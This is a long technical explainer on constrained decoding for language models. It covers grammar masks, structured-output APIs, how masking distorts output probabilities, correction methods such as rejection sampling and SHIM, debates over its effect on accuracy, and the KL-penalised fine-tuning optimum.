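For a simple format, a finite automaton avoids nearly all of this work. The checker for `{"ok":true}` and `{"ok":false}` has only a small number of states, one for each point it can reach in the two strings. Software can list the allowed tokens for each state in advance, so each generation step needs only one lookup.

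Storing a set of allowed tokens for each state stops working when brackets can nest to any depth, because a finite number of states can't keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. A parser tracks them with a stack, a list with the most recently opened bracket on top. There are infinitely many possible stacks, so nobody can store a separate set of tokens for each one. Whether a token is allowed may also depend on several levels of the stack. For example, the token `]}}` is allowed only if the innermost open bracket belongs to a list and the next two belong to objects.

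Li and colleagues describe three ways in which earlier tools saved time:

- They skip any token whose beginning the parser has already rejected. If `{` can't come next, `{"` can't either.
- They group tokens that produce the same terminals and check each group once.
- They sort tokens in advance, for each parser state, into those always allowed, those never allowed and those that depend on the rest of the stack. Only the last group needs checking during generation.

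Some tools also give up part of the guarantee for speed. SynCode, for example, looks at only the first two terminals in each token, so it lets some invalid tokens through.

According to Park and colleagues, earlier tools needed either more than a second per token during generation or more than 30 minutes of preprocessing. Half an hour is acceptable for a fixed grammar, such as a programming language's, but not when each request has its own grammar. Their tool, GreatGramma, precomputes a table with a row for each state of the lexer and a column for each token. Each cell lists the sequences of terminals that the token could produce from that state. During generation, the parser determines which sequences it could accept next, and the tool looks up the matching tokens. This takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token, and preprocessing was on average 17.71 times faster than SynCode's. Park and colleagues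 also found that some existing tools masked valid tokens or never finished preprocessing simple grammars.

Parser stack classification, a 2026 method by Li and colleagues, works out in advance which stacks would accept each token. For example, `]}}` is accepted by every stack with a list on top and two objects below it. Li and colleagues prove that, even though there are infinitely many possible stacks, a finite automaton can always recognise the ones that accept a given token by reading their entries. They then merge the automata for all tokens into one that sorts every possible stack into a finite number of classes, each with a stored mask. At each step, the software reads the stack once and fetches the mask, so the time no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary.

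Li and colleagues report that they compute masks up to 700 times faster than existing methods for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON. The model then generates nearly as fast as it does without constraints. Their method requires preprocessing, which is quick for simple grammars but can take considerable time for complex ones, so they suggest that model developers do it once and share the results.

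LLGuidance, a library Microsoft Research developed between 2023 and 2025, is optimised differently because it constantly has to handle new JSON formats. Its developers report that it starts in about 2 milliseconds and computes a mask in about 50 microseconds on average, on a difficult set of JSON formats. They say other libraries are 10 to 1,000 times slower, partly because of a few very hard cases.

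These numbers come from different grammars and machines, so they can't be used to rank the tools, but they show how much the overhead has shrunk. Computing the masks for a 1,000-token output takes nearly 17 minutes at one second per mask, between 5 and 32 seconds at GreatGramma's speeds, and 0.05 seconds at 50 microseconds per mask.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

Masking requires access to the scores of all tokens. The 2023 paper noted that OpenAI's service didn't provide this access, so outside developers couldn't apply the method to its models. OpenAI had to do the masking itself, which it announced in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). The developer supplies a JSON Schema, a standard description of the fields that an object must have and the type of each. OpenAI converts the schema to a context-free grammar and masks the tokens that the grammar doesn't allow. Its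 earlier JSON mode made valid JSON more likely but didn't guarantee any particular fields.

On OpenAI's own tests with complex schemas, the new GPT-4o model scored 93% with only training to follow schemas, and 100% when the mask was added. An older GPT-4 model without the mask scored under 40%, so the mask accounts for only the last seven points of the improvement. Those points matter a great deal in software, because at 93%, a program that makes ten requests in a row would get ten usable answers less than half the time.

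Anthropic offers a similar feature for its current Claude models, described in Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. Both companies list cases in which the output may not match the schema:

- The model may refuse a request as unsafe. The refusal then takes the place of the structured answer, and the response carries a flag that software can check.
- The output may reach its length limit before it is complete. The mask has kept it completable, but nobody has completed it.

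Anthropic's documentation also warns that capitalisation isn't guaranteed when a schema restricts a field to a fixed list of values. If the list contains "Conversation topic 3", Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3", with no error or warning. An exact mask would exclude that string, so the grammar Anthropic enforces is presumably looser here than the schema. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare values.

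The mask also covers only part of what the model writes. Anthropic applies the grammar to Claude's final answer but not to the reasoning before it. It has a separate strict setting for tool calls, in which a model asks a program to do something, such as search for flights. OpenAI also has a strict setting for tool calls, but it doesn't always apply. According to OpenAI's guide to tool calling, if a developer leaves the setting out, one of the company's two interfaces tries to convert the schema to a form it can enforce. If the conversion fails, the model still tries to follow the schema, but nothing guarantees that it will, and the only sign is "strict: false" in the response. The other interface is not strict unless the developer asks for it. The setting also stops applying when a fine-tuned model calls several tools in one turn.

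Neither company supports every feature of JSON Schema. OpenAI accepts recursive schemas, in which an object can contain more objects of the same kind. Anthropic rejects them, along with minimum and maximum values for numbers and limits on string length. In strict mode, OpenAI requires every field to be present, so developers must express an optional field as one that may be empty.

Complexity also limits which schemas can be enforced. Anthropic allows at most 24 optional fields per request across all strict schemas, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space, so ten could enlarge that part about a thousandfold. It also stops compiling any schema after 180 seconds. Anthropic and OpenAI both store compiled schemas so that only the first request is slow. At launch, OpenAI said this delay was under 10 seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones.

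With GPT-5, OpenAI also began to accept developers' own grammars (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-5 for developers*). Developers can write them as regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, or in Lark, a notation for context-free grammars. LLGuidance enforces both. The service rejects grammars that are too complex and doesn't support some features of Lark.

A grammar can also accept something other than what its author intended. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* gives the example of sentences that must mention a hero or a dragon, then a verb such as "fought", then a treasure or a kingdom, with free text in between. A natural design lists the pieces in order, starting with "any letters, commas and spaces". Because the lexer always takes the longest match, this first piece also consumes "the hero", which consists of letters and a space. OpenAI advises writing the entire sentence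 as a single pattern.

### Reports of outputs that broke the rules

Some developers report outputs that their grammar or schema should have made impossible. One example is an August 2025 thread about GPT-5 on OpenAI's forum, titled *Custom Lark tool outputs are not guaranteed to conform to the CFG?* In one reply, a user shares a grammar for a short passage of reasoning followed by an address in JSON. The user says the model sometimes gets stuck in the street, city or zip fields and produces invalid JSON, but gives no counts or sample output.

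The mask may still have worked. A model that gets stuck inside a text field will eventually hit the length limit, and the truncated output is invalid for the reason OpenAI documents. In the same thread, Michal Moskal suggests testing grammars offline with LLGuidance, which would show developers whether the grammar accepts what they think it does.

*Responses API*, a more detailed report from May 2026, is harder to dismiss. A developer asked GPT-5.4 mini for two text fields in strict mode while also requiring it to search files and the web. In about 20% of 20 runs, the service marked the response as completed even though the JSON was malformed. In every failure, the output omitted the comma and the second field's name, so a colon and a second value directly followed the first value. Without the search tools, none of 20 runs failed.

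If the report is accurate, something went wrong, because no correct mask could allow a colon at that point. The mask might not have been at fault, though. In the sample the developer posted, the first value breaks off mid-sentence, right after "down 1.3". A later step may have deleted a stretch of text, including the comma and the field name, perhaps while removing a web citation marker, but this is only a guess. The samples are also small, and nobody from OpenAI confirms the fault in the report. The developer dealt with the problem by checking every response and retrying up to three times.

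The proof of validity covers only the masking algorithm, but developers use a complete service, where other software handles the text before and after the mask. A program that can't tolerate a malformed file should still parse the output to check it.

### Valid output that goes on forever

The mask ensures that any finished output is valid, but generation might never finish. The proof that a transformer eventually stops no longer applies, because the mask gives EOS zero probability until the string is complete.

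Suppose a format accepts any single balanced group of brackets, such as `[[][]]`. After the first bracket, the model opens another with probability 0.6 and closes one with probability 0.4 at each step. By a standard result on random walks, the probability that it ever closes them all is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. The other third of its outputs never end, even though closing the open brackets would complete them at any point.

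Loops are a more common version of the problem. JSON permits any amount of white space between its symbols, so a model can produce line breaks indefinitely without violating the grammar. This is most likely when the mask has excluded what the model was going to write. Suppose the model would otherwise begin with an apology in ordinary prose, and the only allowed tokens are a line break, with a probability of 0.0001, and `{`, with 0.000001. After rescaling, the line break has a probability of about 0.99. If the scores stay the same, the model will write 100 line breaks on average before the first brace, and a repetitive prefix tends to make further repetition more likely. In the forum thread *Structured model outputs (Responses API) returning invalid JSON 80% of the time*, one reply names such a loop as the probable cause.

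OpenAI's guide describes the same failure in general terms. A model constrained by a grammar can produce very long or repetitive output that is syntactically valid but has the wrong meaning. The guide recommends a tighter grammar, examples in the prompt, a description of the grammar for the model to read, or more reasoning before the answer. It also recommends limiting repetition, for instance with a pattern that allows at most ten characters instead of any number.

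Such a limit stops the loop but doesn't repair the content. In *Responses API + Structured Outputs (gpt-5.6-luna)*, a developer describes an app that asks a short question in Spanish about an ingredient. The JSON always matched the schema, but in about 7% of roughly 55 runs, the question ended with stray text in another script, such as the Japanese word for "please". One output from the live app continued with what looked like the model's reasoning about how to produce valid JSON, until it reached the schema's 250-character limit.

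The developer suspects that the mask wrongly excludes a token that combines the final question mark with the closing quotation mark, which would force the model to choose among tokens to which it assigns low probability. Misaligned tokens can cause this kind of error, but nobody has confirmed this explanation. The developer saw no such text when sending the same requests through OpenAI's other interface, though another user reports the problem there too.

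### What a grammar leaves open

A grammar can only enforce what its rules express. One of OpenAI's examples for GPT-5 accepts timestamps such as "2025-08-07 10:00". Its pattern requires a month from 01 to 12 and a day from 01 to 31, so it also accepts 31 February. A longer pattern could exclude that date, but some rules are beyond any context-free grammar. For example, if variable names can be any length, no context-free grammar can require a program to declare each variable before using it, as many programming languages do.

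A strict grammar can even exclude the right answer. In another of OpenAI's examples, the prompt asks for a database query that finds each customer's five most recent orders. The grammar permits only a simple query that sorts all matching orders by date and takes the first few, so GPT-5 writes a query for the five most recent orders overall. OpenAI presents this as a success, and the query does follow the grammar, but it doesn't find what the prompt asked for, and no query the grammar permits would.

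For the same reason, a grammar can't guarantee that the output is true. The 2023 paper used a grammar to extract facts from text, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. The model could choose only among 2.7 million names and 888 relations from Wikidata, a public database, so it couldn't invent a name. But the grammar accepts every combination of two names and a relation, about 6 × 10^15 in all, and most of these are false.

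The largest gap is the free-text field. When a schema specifies only that a field contains a string, the grammar requires a special form for certain characters, such as quotation marks, and allows nearly everything else. Inside the field, the model gives a positive probability to practically every text, including ungrammatical sentences, false statements and instructions for making a poison, and a JSON object containing any of these is valid.

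## How masking changes what the model says

A grammar mask excludes every invalid output, but it also changes the relative probabilities of the valid ones. Vieira and colleagues found that this made little difference for the tokeniser's rule, but a grammar can distort the distribution much more.

### The exact conditional distribution

The exact method that Vieira and colleagues used for canonical strings extends to any valid set. Removing the invalid strings from the model's distribution and rescaling the rest gives the exact conditional distribution:

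P(x | valid) = P(x) / Z if x is valid, and 0 otherwise.

Z is now the total probability that the model gives to the valid set, so every valid string's probability is multiplied by 1/Z. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) calls the resulting distribution the gold model. Of all the distributions that exclude every invalid string, it has the smallest KL divergence from the original model, −log Z. If valid strings are unlikely under the original model, this divergence is large even though it is the smallest possible.

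*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-bit example to show that masking samples from a different distribution. Suppose a model writes exactly five digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so each of the 32 strings has probability 1/32. The grammar accepts 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so Z is 17/32 and each valid string has an exact conditional probability of 1/17.

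With a mask, the first digit can be 0 or 1, because the grammar allows strings that start with either. The model draws 0 half the time, and after a 0 the mask allows only more 0s. The output is 00000 with probability 1/2, which is 8.5 times as often as it should be.

| Strings | Model alone | Exact conditional | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each string starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
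| The 15 invalid strings together | 15/32 | 0 | 0 |

Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step, before rescaling. Masking divides by this total at every step, so a valid string of n tokens ends up with

masked P(x) = P(x) / (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ).

For 00000 the totals are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. Their product is 1/16, so masking makes the string 16 times as probable. For a string that starts with 1, every total is 1, so its probability stays the same. Masking favours strings that pass through steps where the model put most of its probability on invalid tokens.

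Natural text can show the same effect. Kim and colleagues required a 30-token text to contain the word "amazing". Google's Gemma 2B model produces such a text about once in 435 attempts. A mask for this rule would allow any token until there was just enough room left for the word, and then force it, so nearly every output would end with "amazing". In samples from the exact conditional distribution, Kim and colleagues found that the word's position was spread fairly evenly over the text.

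### The correct weight for each token

The exact conditional distribution also has next-token probabilities, and the definition of conditional probability gives them directly. For a candidate token v,

P(v | prefix, valid) = P(v | prefix) × P(valid | prefix, v) / P(valid | prefix).

The factor P(valid | prefix, v) is the probability that the output ends up valid if the model adds v and then continues without a mask. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it only rescales the probabilities. A correct sampler therefore weights each token by its chance of leading to a valid output.

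In the five-bit example, a string that starts with 0 is valid with probability 1/16, and a string that starts with 1 is always valid. Multiplying these probabilities by 1/2, the model's probability for each first digit, gives weights of 1/32 for 0 and 16/32 for 1, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17. The later digits need no correction.

A mask, by comparison, replaces P(valid | prefix, v) with 1 if any valid completion exists and with 0 if none does. It therefore treats a token that leads to a valid output one time in a million the same as one that always does.

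The correct weight is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible continuation. With 100 tokens still to write, there can be 10^500 continuations, and each candidate token needs its own sum. In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) note that even the probability that a text will end in "love" requires such a sum.

Simpler models allow a shortcut. In a bigram model, what comes next depends only on the last word. If a finite automaton checks the format, software can work backwards from the end of the text and compute one number for each combination of last word and automaton state. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) explains that this works for any model with a limited number of states. A transformer's probabilities depend on the whole prefix, so a number computed for one prefix can't be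 reused for another.

Software can enforce some constraints without computing the sum. If the output must start with certain words, for example, the software can put them in the prefix and let the model continue. Enforcing a required ending is much harder, and so is filling a gap between two fixed passages.

### What the hardness proofs establish

Two theorems indicate that no general shortcut exists for transformers. Both rely on standard classes of problems. A computer can solve any problem in P efficiently, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. For any problem in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, meaning that some problems in NP can't be solved efficiently.

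Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there are an efficient model and an efficient validity check such that no efficient autoregressive model exactly matches the first model's distribution conditioned on passing the check. In their proof, the model writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the check accepts the string if the solution is right. Under the conditional distribution, a puzzle has positive probability only if it has a solution. An efficient autoregressive model of this distribution could therefore be used to test whether a puzzle is solvable, by checking whether its probability is positive. So no efficient autoregressive model can match even the support of the distribution.

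Context-free grammars avoid this difficulty, because a mask allows exactly the right sequences and gets only their probabilities wrong. But Pachet and Roy show that the correct probabilities can be hard to compute even for a rule that fixes the output's length.

The proof builds a model around a logical formula. For the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", the model writes three random bits as the truth values of a, b and c. If they satisfy the formula, it stops. Otherwise, it writes one more symbol and then stops. Four of the eight settings satisfy this formula, so the output has exactly three symbols before EOS with probability 4/8. For a formula with m variables, multiplying the probability of exactly m symbols before EOS by 2^m gives the number of solutions. Counting solutions is #P-hard, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

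Pachet and Roy's model uses probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which softmax never returns. This probably doesn't weaken the result much, because if a softmax model came close enough to 0 and 1, the computed total would differ from the true number of solutions by less than 0.5, and rounding would recover the count.

Both theorems are worst-case results showing that some combinations of model and constraint are hard, but a real model with an ordinary JSON schema may not be one of them. The theorems also concern exact answers, and an estimate of P(valid | prefix, v) may be good enough in practice.

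They also don't rule out drawing exact samples. For the formula above, we could run the model until it produces an output of the right length, which takes two attempts on average. That output is a sample from the exact conditional distribution, drawn without computing Z. This method is impractical only when valid outputs are rare.

### Generating again until the output is valid

This procedure is called rejection sampling. Each attempt produces a particular valid string x with probability P(x) and some valid string with probability Z, so the accepted output is x with probability P(x)/Z. Kim and colleagues show that rejection sampling gives exactly the right distribution if it samples from the original model and continues until it produces a valid string, although Pachet and Roy list it among methods that give biased samples.

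The average number of attempts is 1/Z, as it was for the tokeniser's rule. That is 32/17, or about 1.9, in the five-bit example and 435 for "amazing". It is about 200 for a second test by Kim and colleagues, in which a GPT-2 model had to continue a story that opened sadly and end it with a strongly positive sentence. The number of attempts can grow exponentially with length. If an output has a 95% chance of staying valid at each of 100 steps, only 0.6% of outputs will be valid at the end.

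Kim and colleagues reduce the number of attempts by first training a second model to approximate the exact conditional distribution. They then apply rejection sampling to the second model, a combination they call GUARD. Every output still satisfies the constraint, but the distribution is no longer exact. If G is the exact conditional distribution, T the trained model's and R the distribution of accepted outputs, then

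KL(G, T) = KL(G, R) − log(acceptance rate).

Both terms on the right are zero or more, so training that lowers the left side puts a tighter limit on the remaining distortion and on the extra sampling that rejection requires.

With GUARD, the acceptance rate rose from 0.0023 to 0.416 for "amazing" and from 0.005 to 0.306 for happy endings, while the outputs stayed close to the exact distribution. Training for the first constraint alone took hundreds of thousands of samples. Asking for the word in the prompt also raised the acceptance rate, but "amazing" then tended to appear near the beginning, and the outputs resembled each other more. They scored 0.156 on a measure of shared five-word sequences, compared with 0.032 for the exact distribution and 0.040 for GUARD.

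### Correcting the mask while generating

Several methods keep the mask and try to estimate the missing weight, P(valid | prefix, v).

Grammar-aligned decoding, introduced in 2024 with an algorithm called ASAp, records the dead ends it meets while generating outputs and gives less weight to tokens that lead towards them in later outputs. In the five-bit example, drawing 00000 once would reveal that half the probability is invalid at each of the last four steps. The estimated chance that a string starting with 0 ends up valid would then fall to 1/16, the exact value. Real grammars have far more dead ends, so the method may need many outputs before its estimates are good.

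Sequential Monte Carlo instead extends many partial outputs in parallel. Each has a weight, which the software multiplies at every step by the total probability of the allowed tokens. From time to time it drops partial outputs with low weights and copies those with high ones. With the five-bit grammar, about half of the partial outputs start with 0 and would finish with a weight of 1/16, while the rest keep a weight of 1. The weighted share of 00000 is then

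(1/16) / (1/16 + 1) = 1/17.

This becomes exact only as the number of partial outputs grows without limit. In practice, according to Ahmed and colleagues, the number needed can grow exponentially, a few partial outputs often end up with nearly all the weight, and copying those makes the results less varied.

Özgü and colleagues propose a correction called SHIM, which needs less computation and is fitted once for each combination of grammar and model. They generate 1,000 outputs from the model without a mask and parse each one. For every token, they record the parser's state, the lexer's state and whether the finished output was valid. They then train a small statistical model to predict validity from these records. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of this prediction to the logit of each allowed token. Since SHIM only reweights tokens that the mask already permits, the output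 is still guaranteed to be valid.

The lexer's state is useful because the parser advances only when a terminal is complete. After "(bv" in one grammar, the parser has processed only the opening bracket, while the lexer has already narrowed the operator to three possibilities.

They tested SHIM with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for formulas about rows of bits, and measured each method's KL divergence from the exact conditional distribution. These figures are their results averaged over the grammars.

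| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Mask alone (SynCode) | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| Grammar-aligned decoding (ASAp) | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

For comparison, masking has a divergence of 0.47 in the five-bit example, using natural logarithms. Across the individual grammars, its divergence ranged from 0.006 to 0.522, so some grammars hardly need a correction.

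Grammar-aligned decoding did poorly partly because Özgü and colleagues limited it to 100 samples per grammar, since running it to convergence would have taken too long. The method is slower on larger grammars, and with a full grammar for SQL, the database query language, it took about 84 minutes to produce a single output. SHIM took three to four seconds, but its accuracy was mixed. On three of four SQL tasks, the logistic regression was closer to the exact distribution than the mask was, but it was further away on the fourth, the only task that combined two tables.

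The divergence measure may also understate the distortion. It compares probabilities only over valid strings that the model produced in 1,000 attempts without a mask, and rescales both distributions to that set. If masking greatly raises the probability of a string that the model almost never writes on its own, that string is probably missing from the set, so the measure doesn't count it. SHIM's training has a related weakness, because if only one output in 435 is valid, 1,000 outputs contain about two valid examples to learn from.

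The same next-token rule applies to constraints that no grammar can express, such as a polite tone. Ahmed and colleagues replace the grammar with a classifier that scores whole texts. For each likely next token, they generate a rough continuation, then use the classifier's gradient to estimate scores for many similar continuations at once. The method's outputs satisfied constraints on toxicity, sentiment and topic with a probability above 95%, but it does not guarantee that every output will satisfy them.

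### Training a model to work under the mask

The methods above adjust probabilities during generation. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the model's weights so that it performs better when a mask is on. For each input, the model generates several outputs under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output by how probable it is given the input and by how well the input can be reconstructed from it, so training doesn't require correct answers. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others.

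The frozen copy scores outputs without the mask, because the mask's rescaling can make a string look probable even if the original model gave each of its tokens a very low probability.

Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into written sign-language notation, classifying scientific texts and finding names. Training with two rewards together improved results by an average of 9.8 points over picking the most likely allowed token at each step. On two of the tasks, the trained models matched or beat sequential Monte Carlo and a related sampling method, even though those methods generated ten times as much text. Training with only one of the rewards could make a model worse than it was before training.

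The trained model writes one output per input by always choosing the most probable allowed token, and the second reward favours outputs that preserve information even if the original model gave them a lower probability. The training therefore doesn't correct the model towards the exact conditional distribution. That may be preferable for translation or classification, since users want a good output rather than a representative sample.

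### Whether masking makes answers worse

A distorted distribution doesn't necessarily make the model's answers wrong. In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reason less accurately when they must reason inside a JSON object, and several later studies found similar drops in accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether masking causes these drops.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) argues that masking may make a model's content worse by leading it through prefixes it would rarely produce. If a model would normally begin with "The answer is", the opening brace of a JSON object has a very low probability, but the mask forces the model to produce it, followed by a series of other unlikely tokens. In the paper's example, a model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only a JSON object with the answer. Under the mask it answers 27, which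 is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

However, the distortion in the five-bit example can't explain this error. Every valid output begins with the same forced tokens, so those tokens scale the probability of every answer by the same factor. The exact conditional distribution would also favour 27, and so would rejection sampling. The model needs a different prefix, ideally one that contains the working.

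In Reddy and colleagues' remedy, the model first writes a draft without any constraint, then writes the structured output under the mask with the draft in its prefix. The draft makes the required format more probable and lets the model reason before the mask applies. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, the share of outputs that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion. Averaged over six models and four datasets, it rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

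To separate the effect of the mask from that of the prompt, they tested the models on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, under three conditions. With a plain prompt, the 14-billion-parameter model answered 76.0% correctly. It scored 70.8% when the prompt also described the JSON format, and 47.6% when they added the mask as well. Across all six models, describing the format lowered scores by at most 5.2 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points.

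This result is less decisive than it looks, because the unmasked runs earned credit for a correct answer in any format. In the main experiment, where an output also had to be valid JSON, the same large model scored 47.0% with a prompt alone and 47.6% with the mask. Apparently about a third of its correct answers with the prompt alone were in outputs that a strict JSON program would have rejected. With the mask, those outputs were valid but their answers were wrong.

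Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masking does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their October 2026 proof uses the formula for masked probabilities, which divides a valid string's probability by a product of numbers that are at most 1, so the probability can't fall. If the correct answer is valid, the model is therefore at least as likely to give it with the mask as without. When software always picks the top token, as in most of their tests, the mask changes nothing if the unmasked output is already valid, because it allows every token in that output.

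Their experiments support this. In one task, the model must join the last letters of four names into a word. When the model had to reason inside a JSON object, a mask that enforced only the format raised accuracy by 0 to 63.6 points across ten models. Qwen3.5 9B gained the most, rising from 23.1% to 86.7%, because many of its unmasked outputs failed the format check. Nguyen and colleagues count JSON inside a Markdown code block as a failure, though many programs would accept it.

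| Comparison | Held fixed | Counted as correct | Effect of the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, MATH500, separate test | Prompt | Right answer in any format | −9.4 to −27.6 points |
| Reddy and colleagues, MATH500, main test | Required format | Right answer in valid JSON | −0.4 to +3.4 points |
| Nguyen and colleagues, last letters | Prompt and required format | Right answer in valid JSON | 0 to +63.6 points |

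The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as a usable answer. A mask that forces the model to reason in JSON has a downside for a person who can read answers in any format, but generally not for a program that can use only valid JSON.

Some results do not fit this reconciliation. The proof also covers whole outputs, including any reasoning in them, so an exact mask should never reduce the expected share of outputs that are both valid and correct. Yet on GSM8K, Reddy and colleagues' largest model scored 91.1% with a prompt alone and 86.4% with the mask. Unless this was chance, the runs must have differed in something else, such as the prompt, or the mask must have excluded outputs that the checker accepted. On a third dataset, their published prompt specifies one kind of delimiter around the answer, but their grammar requires another.

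The no-harm result is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares the mask with a single unmasked attempt in which an invalid output counts as wrong. Suppose the correct answer in the five-bit example is 10110. Its probability is 1/32 with or without the mask, so the mask does no harm in Nguyen and colleagues' sense. But without the mask, a program could detect the 15/32 of outputs that are invalid and retry until it got a valid one, which would raise the probability of the correct answer to 1/17. The mask instead turns those invalid outputs into 00000, a wrong answer that a validity check would not catch.

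A mask can help more if it uses knowledge about the answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task, letting it reason freely before giving its answer in JSON. The format mask alone made no difference to its score, but also requiring exactly four letters raised the score from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but answered "oya" without the four-letter requirement and "oyaa" with it.

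Accuracy can fall when the mask contradicts the prompt. In another test, the prompt asked the models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.4% for Qwen3 4B, and by 5.6 to 8.8 points for the other three models. The models usually still expressed the right judgement, which Nguyen and colleagues see as promising for filtering forbidden words.

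Both groups found that letting a model reason freely before the mask applies usually helps. With the mask on in both cases, Qwen3 1.7B got 9.8% of the last-letter problems right when it reasoned inside the JSON object and 65.2% when it reasoned first and only the answer had to be JSON. Qwen3 8B was an exception, scoring slightly higher with its reasoning inside the object. A model can reason freely and then give a masked answer in a single run if the software switches the mask on when the model would otherwise stop. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens to the output.

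## What fine-tuning does to unwanted outputs

In a free-text field, a mask can't block instructions for making a poison, because no practical grammar describes them. Developers instead fine-tune the base model, which means training it further so that its weights give such text less probability. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they prefer by giving each one a score, called the reward. Developers then train the language model to raise the average reward of its outputs.

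### The optimum under a penalty

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt, let P₀(x) be the base model's probability of output x, Q(x) the fine-tuned model's, and r(x) the reward. Training maximises

average of r(x) under Q − β × KL(Q, P₀).

Here KL(Q, P₀) is the average of log(Q(x)/P₀(x)) under Q, using natural logarithms. The positive number β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given departure from the base model.

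The best possible distribution has a simple form:

Q*(x) = P₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of P₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs. To check this, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x) = β log(Q*(x)/P₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective cancels P₀ and leaves

β log Z − β × KL(Q, Q*).

The first term doesn't depend on Q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when Q equals Q*.

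The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so Q* gives positive probability to exactly the same sequences as the base model. For a softmax model, that is every sequence, and only a reward of minus infinity would reduce an output's probability to zero.

Suppose the base model produces an unwanted output with probability 0.001, its reward is 10 below that of all other outputs, and β is 1. Its new probability is

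0.001 × e^−10 / (0.999 + 0.001 × e^−10) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−8,

or about one in 22 million. The other outputs all have the same reward, so their probabilities rise by the same factor, about 1.001, and their proportions don't change.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) proposed this interpretation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence that x is a good output.

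For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the optimum is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A text with a reward of −10 has about one chance in 22,000 of being inoffensive. Conditioning reduces a text's probability to zero only if that chance is exactly zero.

Korbak and colleagues also consider a target with such zeros, for a chatbot that must never use a curse word. The target is the exact conditional distribution for texts without curses. Every softmax model gives some probability to texts with curses, so none can equal this target. KL(Q, target) is therefore infinite for all of them and can't guide training.

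The divergence in the other direction, KL(target, Q), stays finite, and Korbak and colleagues cite a fine-tuning method that minimises it. But like log loss, this divergence barely penalises a small probability on unwanted outputs. If the model gives curses a total probability of one in a million and is otherwise perfect, the divergence is only about one millionth, so minimising it provides almost no incentive to remove the remaining probability.

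### Training without the penalty

If β is zero, the objective is the average reward. The best distribution puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Unwanted outputs then have a probability of exactly zero, but so do nearly all useful ones.

Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Even a perfect reward function wouldn't prevent it, since a model shouldn't always give the same reply to a prompt, even if that reply is the best one. They cite signs of collapse, such as less fluent and less varied text, in tasks including translation and code generation.

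A model with finite logits can approach this optimum but never reach it. Suppose there are two outputs, with rewards of 0 and −10, and each training step changes the gap between their logits in proportion to how much a small change in the gap would affect the average reward. If the bad output has probability p, that effect is 10 × p × (1 − p), which approaches 0 as p does. Once p has fallen to 0.001, each halving takes about twice as many steps as the one before.

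Another obstacle is that training on samples rarely corrects an unlikely output directly. GRPO, a common algorithm, draws a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) note in *F-GRPO* that a group with equal rewards produces no learning signal. If a bad output has a probability of 0.0001 and each group has eight outputs, about 99.9% of groups don't contain it. Training can still affect that output indirectly, because the same weights produce all outputs.

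### How close real training comes

The figure of 4.5 × 10^−8 describes an ideal optimum. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, a paper from Apple dated May 2026, measured how far actual methods fall short. They first prove that the ideal optimum raises the average reward by exactly

β × (KL(Q*, P₀) + KL(P₀, Q*)).

This follows from the expression for r(x) above. If we average r(x) under Q* and subtract its average under P₀, log Z cancels and the two divergences remain. In the worked case they are about 0.001 and 0.009, which add up to the 0.01 rise in average reward, from −0.01 to almost zero.

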